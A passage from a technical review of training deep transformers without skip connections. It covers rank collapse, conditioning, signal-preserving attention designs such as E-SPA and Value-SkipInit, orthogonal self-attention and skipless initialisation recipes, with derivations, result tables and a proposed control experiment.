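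Their theory does not establish that this is the cause. It assumes, without proof, that the output's condition number can stand in for that of the derivatives, and that the worst block limits the whole network. For attention without a softmax, they prove that the condition number of the output is at most $C\kappa(X)^3$, where $\kappa(X)$ is the condition number of the input. This upper limit does not show that the output is badly conditioned. They take $C$ to be close to 1, but $C$ is the product of the condition numbers of three random weight matrices. At a width of 192, a square random matrix typically has a condition number of about 700, so $C$ would be in the hundreds of millions.

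Rank collapse always brings poor conditioning, because the condition number is infinite when all tokens are equal, but poor conditioning can occur without rank collapse. For example, if two of a thousand tokens are identical and every other pair is perpendicular, the condition number is also infinite. A thousand tokens with a cosine of 0.9999 between every pair have almost fully collapsed, yet their condition number is only about 3,200.

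In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji and colleagues attribute poor conditioning to near-uniform attention, which also makes the tokens more alike. They prove that if the scores in each row differ by at most a small amount $\Delta$, the condition number of the attention matrix is at least of order $1/\Delta$. Making attention less uniform therefore improves conditioning and keeps the tokens distinct, so when a network trains after such a change, either effect could be responsible.

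The results with SOAP show that much of the damage in ViT-Base depends on how the optimiser scales its steps, but they don't show why. SOAP takes larger steps in directions where the gradients are consistently small, which could compensate for poor conditioning or for the weak query and key gradients caused by rank collapse. Measuring the cosine similarities between tokens during training would help to distinguish these explanations. If SOAP trained the network while its tokens were still nearly identical, their similarity could not be the main obstacle to training.

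Preventing rank collapse removes only part of the disadvantage of training without skip connections. He and colleagues' best skipless language model, modified to prevent collapse, still needed about five times as many training steps as a standard one. Deep convolutional networks without skip connections also train slowly under ordinary optimisers, but catch up when the optimiser accounts more fully for how gradients in different directions are related. The most plausible explanation is that near-uniform attention stops deep language models from learning, and that poor conditioning slows skipless networks even when their tokens remain distinct.

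### Why some networks slow down and others stop

Depth explains part of the difference. In a causal network with near-uniform attention, averaging halves the gap between the first two tokens at every layer. After 12 layers, about 0.02 per cent of the gap remains, which an optimiser can still amplify. After 36 layers, the remaining fraction is $1.5\times10^{-11}$, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, about $6\times10^{-8}$. Even the first and last of 512 tokens then differ by only about $10^{-8}$ of their length. At this precision the tokens are almost exactly equal, so the upper layers cannot learn to tell them apart.

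A deep network also has to change more before it recovers. Suppose training raises the fraction of token differences that each layer preserves to 0.8. A 12-layer network then preserves 7 per cent of them from input to output, but a 36-layer network preserves only 0.03 per cent. For the 36-layer network to preserve 7 per cent, the fraction for each layer would have to reach 0.93. This is why rank collapse can slow training in a shallow network but block it in a deep one with the same kind of attention.

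But depth cannot be the whole explanation. ViT-Base reached 61.4 per cent even though it has no causal mask and, with near-uniform attention, its tokens should merge within two or three layers.

The task may explain this. An image classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so all its tokens can share a vector as long as different images produce different vectors. The whole image also shares one error, so averaging gradients over positions preserves it. A language model has to predict a different token at each position, and averaging cancels most of the errors it needs to learn from. An average of raw patches is probably too crude to separate 1,000 classes that well, so ViT-Base must also have learned some selective attention during training.

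Neither account explains well why ViT-Tiny failed to train on Tiny-ImageNet. It has the same depth as ViT-Base, was trained on the same kind of task, and kept its feed-forward skips. Its loss diverged instead of levelling off, which suggests unstable updates more than vanishing gradients. A learning rate too high for the network with skips removed could cause this divergence. The published comparisons differ in task, width and training recipe as well as depth, so they don't show the depth at which networks fail to train rather than train slowly.

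### A control experiment

A small experiment could separate the two main explanations. It needs one skipless transformer without a causal mask, with a width of 512, sequences of 256 random tokens and a normalisation layer before every sublayer. The normalisation keeps vector lengths equal in all versions. The experimenter trains the same network on two tasks:

- **Copying:** every position outputs its own input token.
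- **Counting:** every position outputs the most common token in the sequence.

A network whose tokens have merged can still count how often each token appears, because an average of the token vectors contains their frequencies, but it cannot copy its input, because every position gives the same output. If merging is what prevents training, deep networks should learn to count long before they learn to copy. If they learn neither, another problem must be preventing training as well.

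To separate merging from poor conditioning, the experimenter compares three versions of the network on the copying task. The first has ordinary attention. The second adds a constant to each token's attention score with itself, which keeps the tokens apart at initialisation. The third adds the same constant, but its value and output weights shrink some directions a thousandfold. With 256 tokens and a width of 512, these weights must shrink more than 256 directions, because otherwise enough directions remain to keep the condition number low. Shrinking 300 leaves 212, which is too few to keep the condition number low but enough to keep random tokens nearly perpendicular.

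| Version | Tokens at initialisation | Conditioning | Result if merging is the obstacle | Result if conditioning is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | nearly identical | poor | stalls | stalls |
| Attention favours each token itself | distinct | good | trains | trains |
| The same, with shrunken directions | distinct | poor | trains | stalls |

The third version's result distinguishes between the explanations, so its starting state needs checking. The experimenter should measure the cosines and the condition number after every attention layer, and adjust the shrinkage until the condition number matches the ordinary network's as closely as the arithmetic allows. No version can have both nearly identical tokens and good conditioning, because merging tokens raises the condition number.

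Each version should be trained at depths of 2, 6, 12, 24 and 36 layers, with both AdamW and SOAP and at least three seeds. The learning rate should be tuned separately for every combination, because the effect of a badly chosen rate could otherwise be mistaken for a property of the network. Runs that stall should continue for at least five times as long as the standard network needs, to distinguish slow learning from no learning. A version with skip connections should also be trained to confirm that both tasks can be learned at every depth.

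## Preventing collapse by changing the attention operation

The 36-block language model of He and colleagues, which stalls without skip connections, does train if its attention matrices have a suitable form at initialisation. To find that form, they consider an attention-only network in which all heads of a layer share one attention matrix. After layer $\ell$ the token representations are $\Pi_\ell X_0 W$, where $\Pi_\ell = A_\ell\cdots A_1$ and $W$ is the product of all value and output weights so far. If those weight matrices are orthogonal, $W$ leaves every inner product between tokens unchanged, and the kernel matrix is

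$$\Sigma_\ell = \Pi_\ell\,\Sigma_0\,\Pi_\ell^\top.$$

This equation is exact at any width. The task is then to choose attention matrices whose product keeps the tokens distinct and their lengths steady. The matrices cannot have negative entries, because they come from a softmax, and they must be lower triangular if the mask is causal.

### Identity attention and Value-SkipInit

The identity matrix meets all these requirements, because a token that attends only to itself never changes its angle to the others. But a softmax produces the identity only if each token's score with itself is much higher than its other scores. The attention-weighted covariance in the query gradient is then zero, so training cannot change the queries and keys, and the tokens never start exchanging information.

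Value-SkipInit avoids this by adding the identity outside the softmax. The layer computes

$$(\alpha I + \beta A)\,XW^V,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are trainable numbers that start at 1 and 0. In the first training step the query and key gradients are still zero, because they are proportional to $\beta$, but $\beta$ itself has a gradient. Once it has moved away from zero, the queries and keys start to learn as well.

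He and colleagues concede that this design isn't strictly skipless, since $\alpha I$ is a skip connection around the averaging. Unlike with an ordinary skip connection, each token still passes through the value and output weights. This avoids one of the objections to skip connections, that the raw input reappears unchanged in every later layer.

### Attention matrices that cancel

The other two methods let tokens mix from the start. They write each attention matrix as $A_\ell = L_\ell L_{\ell-1}^{-1}$, so that neighbouring factors cancel in the product:

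$$\Pi_\ell = L_\ell L_{\ell-1}^{-1}\,L_{\ell-1}L_{\ell-2}^{-1}\cdots L_1L_0^{-1} = L_\ell L_0^{-1}.$$

If $L_0L_0^\top=\Sigma_0$, the kernel matrix after layer $\ell$ is $L_\ell L_\ell^\top$. A designer can therefore choose a target kernel matrix for each layer and set $L_\ell$ to its Cholesky factor, the unique lower-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal for which $L_\ell L_\ell^\top$ equals the target. Inverses and products of lower-triangular matrices are also lower triangular, so the attention matrices satisfy the causal mask. If the input tokens are perpendicular and have unit length, $L_0$ is the identity.

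The remaining requirement is that no attention weight is negative. He and colleagues prove that two families of targets meet it:

- **U-SPA**, or Uniform Signal Preserving Attention, gives every pair of tokens the same cosine $\rho_\ell$, which must not fall from one layer to the next.
- **E-SPA**, or Exponential Signal Preserving Attention, gives tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ the cosine $e^{-\gamma_\ell|i-j|}$, where $\gamma_\ell$ must not rise from one layer to the next.

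Two tokens are enough to try out U-SPA. For a target cosine $\rho$, the Cholesky factor has the rows $(1,0)$ and $(\rho,\sqrt{1-\rho^2})$. With target cosines of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, the two attention matrices are

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.300&0.954\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.228&0.908\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row of $A_2A_1$ is $(0.228+0.908\times0.300,\ 0.908\times0.954)=(0.500,\ 0.866)$. It has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the first row, as intended. Reducing the cosine from 0.5 back to 0.3 would require a second row of $(-0.251,\ 1.101)$, but a softmax cannot produce a negative weight.

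Both methods let tokens become more alike with depth, but they set the final similarity in advance. U-SPA normally raises the cosine in equal steps to 0.8 at the last block, whether the network has 12 blocks or 100. E-SPA ends at $\gamma=0.005$, which gives neighbouring tokens a cosine of 0.995 and tokens 500 positions apart a cosine of 0.08. The mean over a sequence of 512 is about 0.50. Even neighbouring tokens differ by a tenth of their length, whereas the first and last of 512 tokens differ by only about $10^{-8}$ in the unmodified 36-layer causal network described in the previous section.

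E-SPA gives the diagonal entries of $A_\ell$ one shared value in every block, except for the first token's entry, which is always 1. With 36 blocks and a final $\gamma$ of 0.005, the shared value is $0.0998^{1/36}\approx0.94$.

Without a causal mask, the symmetric square root of the target kernel matrix can replace the Cholesky factor. He and colleagues derive non-negative weights for U-SPA in this case, but for E-SPA they checked only numerically that the weights are non-negative.

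### Building the matrices into a softmax layer

The rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ don't sum to one, so a softmax cannot produce them directly. He and colleagues split each matrix into $A=DP$, where $D$ is diagonal and the rows of $P$ sum to one. The layer then computes

$$D\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B\right)XW^V,\qquad B=\log P,$$

with the causal mask applied as usual. In the two-token example, the second row of $A_1$ sums to 1.254. Dividing by this gives the softmax weights 0.239 and 0.761, whose logarithms, −1.43 and −0.27, are the bias terms. Averaging two perpendicular tokens with these weights would shrink the result to 0.80 of their length, and the factor of 1.254 in $D$ restores it.

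The scores have to be zero at initialisation for the bias alone to determine the attention. Setting the query weights to zero ensures this, even with RoPE, a common positional method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The query weights can still be trained from zero because their gradient has the key weights as a factor. The key gradient has the query weights as a factor, so the key weights start to change one step later. Setting the key weights to zero instead, or giving both small random values, worked about as well in the experiments, but larger random values slowed training because they disturbed the intended attention pattern.

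$B$ and $D$ stay fixed while the scores change, so training can override the initial pattern, though less easily in deeper blocks. In the first of 36 E-SPA blocks, a token attends equally to itself and the previous token if its score with the previous token is 1.06 higher than its score with itself. In the last block, the difference must be about 7.3.

Both methods also need a correction for repeated tokens in real text, because copies of a token have parallel vectors, whose sum is longer than the construction assumes. In a calculation with 100 tokens where 5 per cent of pairs were repeats, leaving out the correction made the average length of the token vectors under E-SPA grow uncontrollably in the deeper blocks. For U-SPA, starting the targets at the expected fraction of repeated pairs corrects the problem. E-SPA needs an additional rescaling at each position, computed from the same fraction.

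### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer changes the kernel matrix between two attention layers. In principle, the next attention matrix could cancel this change too, by using the Cholesky factor of the kernel matrix that the feed-forward layer produces. But the resulting attention weights might be negative. He et al. therefore ignore the feed-forward layers when constructing the attention, and choose activation functions that change the cosines only slightly.

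Deep Kernel Shaping shifts and rescales the input and output of a standard activation such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The constants, which come from formulas for wide networks, keep token lengths steady and make the activation more nearly linear. The reshaped layers also slightly lower the cosines between tokens, which counteracts collapse. Tailored Activation Transformation (TAT) similarly adjusts leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. An ordinary ReLU layer raises the cosine between perpendicular tokens from 0 to 0.32. A leaky ReLU layer raises it to 0.06 with a slope of 0.5, and to 0.002 with a slope of 0.9.

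The kernel matrices of an untrained E-SPA network with reshaped GELU layers agreed well with those calculated for an infinitely wide network without feed-forward layers, which supports the approximation. The trained network's matrices changed considerably during training, but nearby tokens remained more alike than distant ones.

### Training results

The table gives the training loss in nats of the 36-block model on WikiText-103 after 100,000 steps. The first number in each cell is for a vanilla transformer and the second for one with normalisation layers.

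| Method | GELU with Deep Kernel Shaping | Leaky ReLU with TAT | Ordinary GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-SPA | 2.79 / 2.99 | 2.89 / 3.00 | 2.93 / 2.86 |
| U-SPA | 2.99 / 3.17 | 3.04 / 3.24 | 3.25 / 3.10 |
| Value-SkipInit | 3.26 / 3.20 | 3.32 / 3.23 | 3.17 / 3.18 |

All of these networks learned far more than the unmodified one, whose loss stalled around 7.5. Reshaping the activations was optional with GELU, and so were the normalisation layers. The result for U-SPA with ordinary GELU and no normalisation is the least certain, because its reported standard deviation over three seeds is 0.8, compared with at most 0.04 for the others.

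The best result is 1.03 nats worse than the standard transformer's 1.76, so the skipless model gives the correct next token a probability about 2.8 times lower (as a geometric mean). Part of that gap is due to the standard model overfitting. On held-out text, E-SPA matched the standard model after about 4.5 times as many steps.

E-SPA probably outperforms the other two methods partly because its neighbouring tokens start out more alike than distant ones, which gives the network rough information about each token's position. Without RoPE, the validation perplexity (the exponential of the average loss on held-out text) was 22.1 for E-SPA, 28.1 for U-SPA and 34.4 for Value-SkipInit. With RoPE, which gives every model positional information, the figures were 20.0, 23.2 and 27.5, so the differences shrank but remained. Value-SkipInit keeps tokens furthest apart at initialisation but has the highest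 perplexity, so keeping tokens as distinct as possible isn't the best design goal.

On C4, a larger collection of web text, a 32-block E-SPA model took about five times as many steps as a standard transformer to reach the same training loss. Its average accuracy on five common-sense tests was 48.9 per cent after 200,000 steps, compared with 49.3 per cent for the standard model after 50,000. These tests don't distinguish the models well, because both scored close to chance on some of them. E-SPA combined with suitably weighted skip connections, still without normalisation, matched the standard model in the same number of steps. The slow training therefore comes from the missing skip connections, not from E-SPA's attention.

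He and colleagues also trained vanilla E-SPA networks of three depths on WikiText-103. These networks had a width of 512, half that of the models in the table above, so the two sets of losses aren't comparable.

| Training steps | 36 blocks | 72 blocks | 108 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

A network of 108 blocks can therefore train without skip connections or normalisation. The extra depth may not be worth the extra computation, however, because each training step takes about three times as much computation with 108 blocks as with 36. After 400,000 steps, the 108-block network had used about 20 per cent more computation than the 36-block network had after a million, but its loss was still 0.58 higher.

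### Subtracting the average

Attention can also be changed by removing the uniform average that makes tokens alike. Nait Saada and colleagues replace the attention matrix with

$$A^\perp = A-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

which takes out the large singular value that near-uniform attention produces. They prove that for orthonormal inputs, the stable rank of the kernel matrix after one such layer grows in proportion to the number of tokens, where it would otherwise fall to 1. They add that Ali et al. (2023) used the same subtraction in centred attention and reported better image segmentation.

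Giorlandino and Goldt call their version gain-controlled attention, after a mechanism in neuroscience. It subtracts the mean value vector of the sequence from every output of the attention layer. This is the same as subtracting $\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ from the attention matrix, because multiplying the value vectors by $\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ gives each token the mean value vector.

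The formulas for near-uniform attention in the section on query and key weights show what the subtraction does to the cosines. The rows of $A^\perp$ sum to zero, so whatever all tokens share cancels. For long sequences with a common cosine $c$ and score variance $v$, this leaves

$$c'\approx\frac{e^{vc(1-c)}-1}{e^{v(1-c)}-1}.$$

The new cosine is below $c$ whenever $c$ is between 0 and 1. With unit score variance and 1,024 tokens, ordinary attention raises a cosine from 0.37 to 0.999, while the modified layer lowers it to 0.30.

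The subtraction removes the same vector from every token, however, so it doesn't change the differences between them. With 1,024 perpendicular tokens and $v=1$, the modified layer's outputs have 4 per cent of the length of its inputs. A normalisation layer can restore the length, which amplifies the differences because nothing else remains. Without normalisation, the shorter tokens produce smaller scores in the next layer, and the attention there is much closer to uniform. The length falls to about two millionths of its original value after two layers and $3\times10^{-19}$ after three. Nait Saada and colleagues counteract the shrinkage with larger value weights.

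If attention is exactly uniform, $A^\perp$ is zero and every attention layer outputs zeros. A network with skip connections would still pass its tokens on, but in a skipless transformer with two or more such layers, no error signal could get back through the upper layers, so the lower ones would not learn. The subtraction therefore can't be combined with zero initial queries unless a bias makes the attention uneven, as in E-SPA.

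The 30-layer masked language model that Giorlandino and Goldt trained with this attention had skip connections of standard strength. When the query and key weights were small, the attention branches contributed almost nothing at initialisation, so the network started out as a stack of feed-forward layers with skip connections.

Depth also remains a problem if the remainders $A^\perp$ behave like independent random matrices. For 1,024 tokens, the product of twelve such matrices has a stable rank of about 30. Rank falls far more slowly than under ordinary attention, but E-SPA avoids this loss because factors of its successive attention matrices cancel when multiplied.

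A causal model cannot subtract the average over the whole sequence, because that average includes later tokens. It can instead subtract, at each position, the average over that token and its predecessors. The first token's output is then always zero, because it attends only to itself, and the second token's output is always a multiple of the difference between the first two.

### Orthogonal Self-Attention

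Zhang and Martens abandon the softmax in Orthogonal Self-Attention, published in February 2026. They build the attention matrix from queries and keys as

$$A=\exp(S),\qquad S=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d_v}}\left(QK^\top-KQ^\top\right),$$

where $\exp$ is the matrix exponential, $d_v$ is the length of a query, key or value vector, and $\alpha$ is trainable. Swapping rows and columns changes the sign of $S$, and the exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation. Weights can be negative and rows need not sum to one, so the layer doesn't average.

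For two tokens, $A$ has the rows $(\cos\theta,-\sin\theta)$ and $(\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$ for some angle $\theta$. Perpendicular tokens of equal length stay perpendicular for any $\theta$. For other pairs, both the angle between the tokens and their lengths can change. For example, two unit-length tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.5 become perpendicular at $\theta=45°$, with squared lengths of 0.5 and 1.5. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are 1.5 and 0.5 both before and after the rotation.

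Zhang and Martens prove that these eigenvalues persist through any number of layers in an attention-only network with one head and orthogonal value and output weights. The theorem doesn't cover the network they recommend, because its initialisation for queries and keys requires at least two heads. A small initial $\alpha$ should still prevent collapse in that network, because it makes every head's matrix close to the identity.

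Computing the exponential directly would take time proportional to $n^3$. But $S$ has rank at most $2d_v$, so the calculation can take place in that smaller space:

$$\exp(S)=I+M\left(\exp(M^\top SM)-I\right)M^\top,$$

where the columns of $M$ are an orthonormal basis for the queries and keys. Time and memory then grow only linearly with the number of tokens. The formula also exposes an identity matrix inside the layer, which has much the same role as the one in Value-SkipInit.

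The method cannot work with a causal mask, which makes the attention matrix lower triangular. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so the inverse would be upper triangular. But the inverse of a lower-triangular matrix is also lower triangular, so the matrix must be diagonal, and a diagonal matrix doesn't mix tokens.

The experimental evidence for orthogonal attention is slight so far. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an image classifier with orthogonal attention and neither skip connections nor normalisation generalised as well as a standard one and trained nearly as fast. It did better than one with softmax attention and no skip connections, but that classifier also learned the task, so MNIST is too easy to show whether the method can train networks that would otherwise fail to learn. Zhang and Martens expect larger differences on harder data.

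### Carrying attention scores between layers

*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (November 2025) keeps the softmax but gives each layer a memory of earlier scores. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, which are models of associative memory. Each layer computes

$$H_\ell=\mu H_{\ell-1}+(1-\mu)\frac{Q_\ell K_\ell^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad A_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(H_\ell),$$

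where $\mu$ sets how much of the old scores to keep. When tokens merge and attention would normally flatten, the scores from earlier layers, where the tokens still differed, help to keep it uneven.

The paper bounds the token spread $s$ after one layer by the larger of two terms, one proportional to $(1-\mu)s^3$ and the other to $\mu s$. When the spread is small, the linear term is larger, so the bound allows collapse at an exponential rate instead of a doubly exponential one. The paper describes this as avoiding exponential decay, but repeating the linear term over $L$ layers still gives a constant to the power $L$. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it can't show that the tokens stay apart.

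At initialisation the memory may even speed up the first merging of tokens. With $\mu=0.5$ and a memory that starts at zero, averaging independent random scores reduces their variance to at most a third of its original value, which makes attention closer to uniform. Any benefit probably comes later, once the layers are trained and their scores are useful to pass on.

The paper reports accuracies on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for networks based on ViT-Tiny, without skip connections:

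| Layers | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, carried scores | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, carried scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% | 65.4% | 30.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 63.7% | 79.8% | 40.1% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 85.7% | 32.3% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 48.6% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 49.9% |
| 12 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The gains at four and eight layers are large, but at twelve layers both networks do no better than guessing. The new design also gains about ten points with a single layer, where there is no earlier layer to take scores from. Some other difference between the designs must cause that gain, and it may contribute at greater depths too. The paper's larger tests kept their skip connections, including one in which GPT-2 Small's perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 22.9 to 20.7.

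### Choosing between the methods

The table compares these designs on three practical questions. The first column shows whether a layer contains its own path for unmixed tokens, which would mean it is not truly skipless. The last column concerns fast attention code such as FlashAttention, which computes the softmax in small blocks and never stores the full matrix of attention weights. The entries in that column are based on the formulas, not on timing tests.

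| Method | Skip inside the layer | Causal mask | Fast attention code | Main training test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-SkipInit | Yes, around the averaging | Yes | Yes, unchanged | 36-block language model, no skip connections |
| U-SPA | No, but favours each token itself | Yes | If it accepts a bias | 36-block language model, no skip connections |
| E-SPA | No, but favours each token itself | Yes | If it accepts a bias | Language models of up to 108 blocks, no skip connections |
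| Subtracting the average | No | Only with a running average | Yes, unchanged | 30-layer masked language model, with skip connections |
| Orthogonal Self-Attention | Yes, an identity term | No | Needs its own code | MNIST classifier, no skip connections |
| Carried scores | For scores, not tokens | Yes | Poor fit | Image classifiers of up to 12 layers, no skip connections |

Of the methods that train deep language models, E-SPA and U-SPA are the closest to skipless attention. Their large self-weights act similarly to a skip connection at initialisation, but a token that attends more to others must attend less to itself. In Value-SkipInit, the strength of the direct path does not depend on the attention weights.

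E-SPA's bias is also easy to compute. Below the diagonal, it falls by the same amount with each extra position of distance, except in the first column, so the code can generate it as needed without storing an $n\times n$ table. Subtracting the average is even simpler, since the code only has to compute one mean vector after an ordinary attention call.

Fast attention code is designed mainly to avoid storing the full table of scores, but carrying scores between layers requires that table. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens and 32 heads, it takes 4.3 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The code could avoid storing it by joining the queries and keys of all earlier layers into longer vectors, but the scores would then take more computation with every layer.

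## Preventing collapse by choosing the initial weights

E-SPA and the other designs in the previous section change how attention works. *Cutting the Skip* (Ji et al., released on 30 September 2025 and published at ICLR 2026) removes the skip connections from the standard block and otherwise changes only the initial weights, so fast attention code runs unmodified. Its theory is about conditioning, not the kernel matrix, but the resulting recipe also keeps token representations distinct.

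### How a skip connection improves conditioning

Ji and colleagues attribute the difficulty of training without skip connections to a large condition number $\kappa$ of the network's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every weight. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest.

The columns of $J$ that belong to one sublayer form its block Jacobian $J_\ell$. By the chain rule, $J_\ell$ contains one factor for each later sublayer. If $K_i$ is the derivative of sublayer $i$'s output with respect to its input, leaving out any skip connection, that factor is

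$$K_i + I \ \text{ with a skip connection,}\qquad K_i \ \text{ without one.}$$

The identity matrix appears because the skip connection adds the input unchanged. If $K_i$ is symmetric with eigenvalues from 0.001 to 1, its condition number is 1,000, while that of $K_i+I$ is about 2. Adding the identity does not always help, since it would turn an eigenvalue of −1 into 0.

To get from single blocks to the whole network, Ji and colleagues keep the assumption from *Always Skip Attention* that the worst block sets the limit:

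$$\kappa(J)\le\max_\ell \kappa(J_\ell).$$

This is not true in general. Two blocks with one column each, $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.01)$, both have a condition number of 1, but the matrix that joins them has a condition number of about 200. The assumption is approximately right if columns from different blocks are nearly perpendicular and the blocks are similar in size. Ji and colleagues did not check these conditions in their networks, and they justify the simplification by their training results.

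They treat attention as the worst block. Its derivative is

$$K_\ell = (W^V_\ell W^O_\ell)^\top\otimes A_\ell + E_\ell,$$

where $E_\ell$ collects the effect of the input on the attention weights. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second, so the condition number of the first term is $\kappa(W^V_\ell W^O_\ell)\,\kappa(A_\ell)$. The recipe makes both of these factors small.

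### The recipe

For the value and output weights, Ji and colleagues draw a random square matrix, compute its singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, and set $W^V=cU$ and $W^O=cV^\top$. The product is $c^2$ times an orthogonal matrix, so its condition number is 1, compared with typically a few thousand for a random $768\times768$ matrix. They use $c=3$, which makes the attention output nine times longer than $c=1$ would, but the next normalisation layer removes this factor. The scale probably matters mainly because larger weights change direction more slowly in training.

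For the query and key weights they choose

$$W^Q W^{K\top}=\alpha Z+\beta I,$$

where the entries of $Z$ are independent normal variables with variance $1/d$. Trockman and Kolter had introduced this form in 2023 as "mimetic initialisation" for ordinary transformers. The constants are $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.6$ for ViT-Base, and $\alpha=1.8$ and $\beta=1$ for the smaller ViT-Small. The feed-forward weights are orthogonal matrices, scaled to preserve the root mean square of their input.

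The term $\beta I$ makes a token's score with itself proportional to its squared length. For example, if three perpendicular tokens have length 4 in 16 dimensions, with $\beta=1$ and no noise, each has a score of $16/\sqrt{16}=4$ with itself and 0 with the others. Each token therefore gives itself $e^4/(e^4+2)\approx 0.96$ of its attention.

If every token gives weight $w$ to itself and splits the rest evenly among the others, attention multiplies the differences between tokens by $\lambda=(nw-1)/(n-1)$ and leaves their shared part unchanged. The condition number of the attention matrix $A$ is then $1/\lambda$, so in this simple case keeping $A$ well conditioned also keeps the tokens distinct. For an illustrative $10\times10$ score matrix, Ji and colleagues found a condition number of about 1.1 with $\beta=5$ and about 730 with $\beta=0$.

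Their proof that $K_\ell$ as a whole is well conditioned is weaker. It requires $E_\ell$ to be small, and they estimate its size as proportional to $\alpha e^{-\beta}$. For the ViT-Base constants, $\alpha e^{-\beta}$ is 1.1, which is not small. But the estimate leaves out the width, and the identity's contribution to a score grows as $\beta\sqrt d$ when $d_k=d$, so the true $E_\ell$ may be much smaller than the estimate implies.

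### When tokens stop attending to themselves

Ji and colleagues point out that a multiple of the identity in the weights does not guarantee that each token has its highest score with itself. A token can score higher with another token if, for example, their vectors differ in length. The token $(1,0)$ scores 1 with itself but 2 with $(2,1)$. A normalisation layer before the attention prevents this.

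Similar tokens are a harder problem. For tokens of equal length with a common cosine $c$, the self-score exceeds the others by only $\beta\sqrt d\,(1-c)$. In the three-token example, raising the cosine from 0 to 0.9 lowers the weight on the token itself from 0.96 to 0.43. Longer sequences also lower this weight, because attention is spread over more tokens. With 200 perpendicular tokens instead of three, the weight is 0.22.

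The table tracks 200 initially perpendicular tokens through skipless blocks with the ViT-Base value of $\beta$. The calculation assumes one head of width 768, ignores the noise $Z$, and uses the wide-layer formula for an ordinary GELU layer. Under that formula, the layer raises the cosine between perpendicular tokens to 0.19.

| Block | Cosine before attention | Weight on the token itself | Cosine after the block |
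|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

At first, the tokens become more similar mainly because of the feed-forward layers. Once they are similar enough, each token stops attending mainly to itself, and attention merges them within two blocks. A real ViT-Base has 12 heads and patches that are not perpendicular, so its tokens may collapse at a different depth. But the collapse would still be sudden, because the design protects the tokens only while they are distinct. E-SPA avoids this failure because its bias doesn't depend on the tokens.

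### Results on images

With AdamW, the recipe raised the skipless ViT-Base's ImageNet accuracy from 61.4 to 78.1 per cent, compared with 80.3 for the standard network. With SOAP, the skipless network reached 80.8 per cent and the standard network 80.1. For a fair comparison, Ji and colleagues turned off drop path, a regularisation method that randomly disables whole branches and needs skip connections to work. The standard network might have done better with it.

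They also trained ViT-Small without labels, using DINO, and tested the frozen features on segmentation and object discovery. For segmentation, a linear classifier assigns a class to each part of an image, and the score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. For object discovery, an algorithm locates the main object from the features alone. Higher scores are better throughout. They trained all networks for 300 epochs.

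| Test | AdamW, skips | AdamW, skipless | SOAP, skips | SOAP, skipless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, one layer: VOC2012 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 51.3 | 57.6 |
| Segmentation, one layer: COCO-Stuff | 24.6 | 24.9 | 21.3 | 23.5 |
| Segmentation, one layer: ADE20K | 23.7 | 22.5 | 20.5 | 21.3 |
| Segmentation, several layers: VOC2012 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 59.5 |
| Segmentation, several layers: COCO-Stuff | 26.7 | 28.0 | 25.9 | 25.1 |
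| Segmentation, several layers: ADE20K | 26.0 | 26.3 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| Object discovery: VOC2012 | 32.3 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 63.2 |
| Object discovery: COCO20k | 21.2 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 46.7 |

On ADE20K, the skipless network scored lower than the network with skip connections when the classifier used features from one layer and was trained with AdamW. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's complex scenes, which require both fine and coarse features. Skip connections mix these features in every layer, while a skipless network keeps them in separate layers. Giving the classifier features from several layers put the skipless network ahead by 0.3 points.

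With SOAP and features from several layers, the skipless network scored lower than the network with skip connections on all three datasets. It had scored higher after 200 epochs, when it reached 64.8 on VOC2012, so the last 100 epochs made its features worse for this purpose.

The gains are largest in object discovery, where a skipless network with 9 layers scored 34.8 on VOC2012, against 32.3 for the standard network with 12. But the score is very sensitive to how the network is trained. Changing the optimiser alone raised the standard network's score on VOC2012 by 17 points, close to the 21 points gained by removing its skip connections under AdamW.

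### A 24-layer language model

The first language-model test of this approach came in May 2026. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, report that the earlier recipe struggles beyond 12 layers. They trained a 24-layer model with 194 million parameters on 13 billion tokens of educational web text, using three changes:

- **Orthogonal weights throughout.** Each head starts with nearly the same scaled orthogonal matrix for its queries and keys, which again favours a token's score with itself.
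- **An optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole.** They used KL Shampoo, a relative of SOAP.
- **A temperature that depends on depth.** Layer $\ell$ multiplies its attention scores by $1.1^{-\ell}$.

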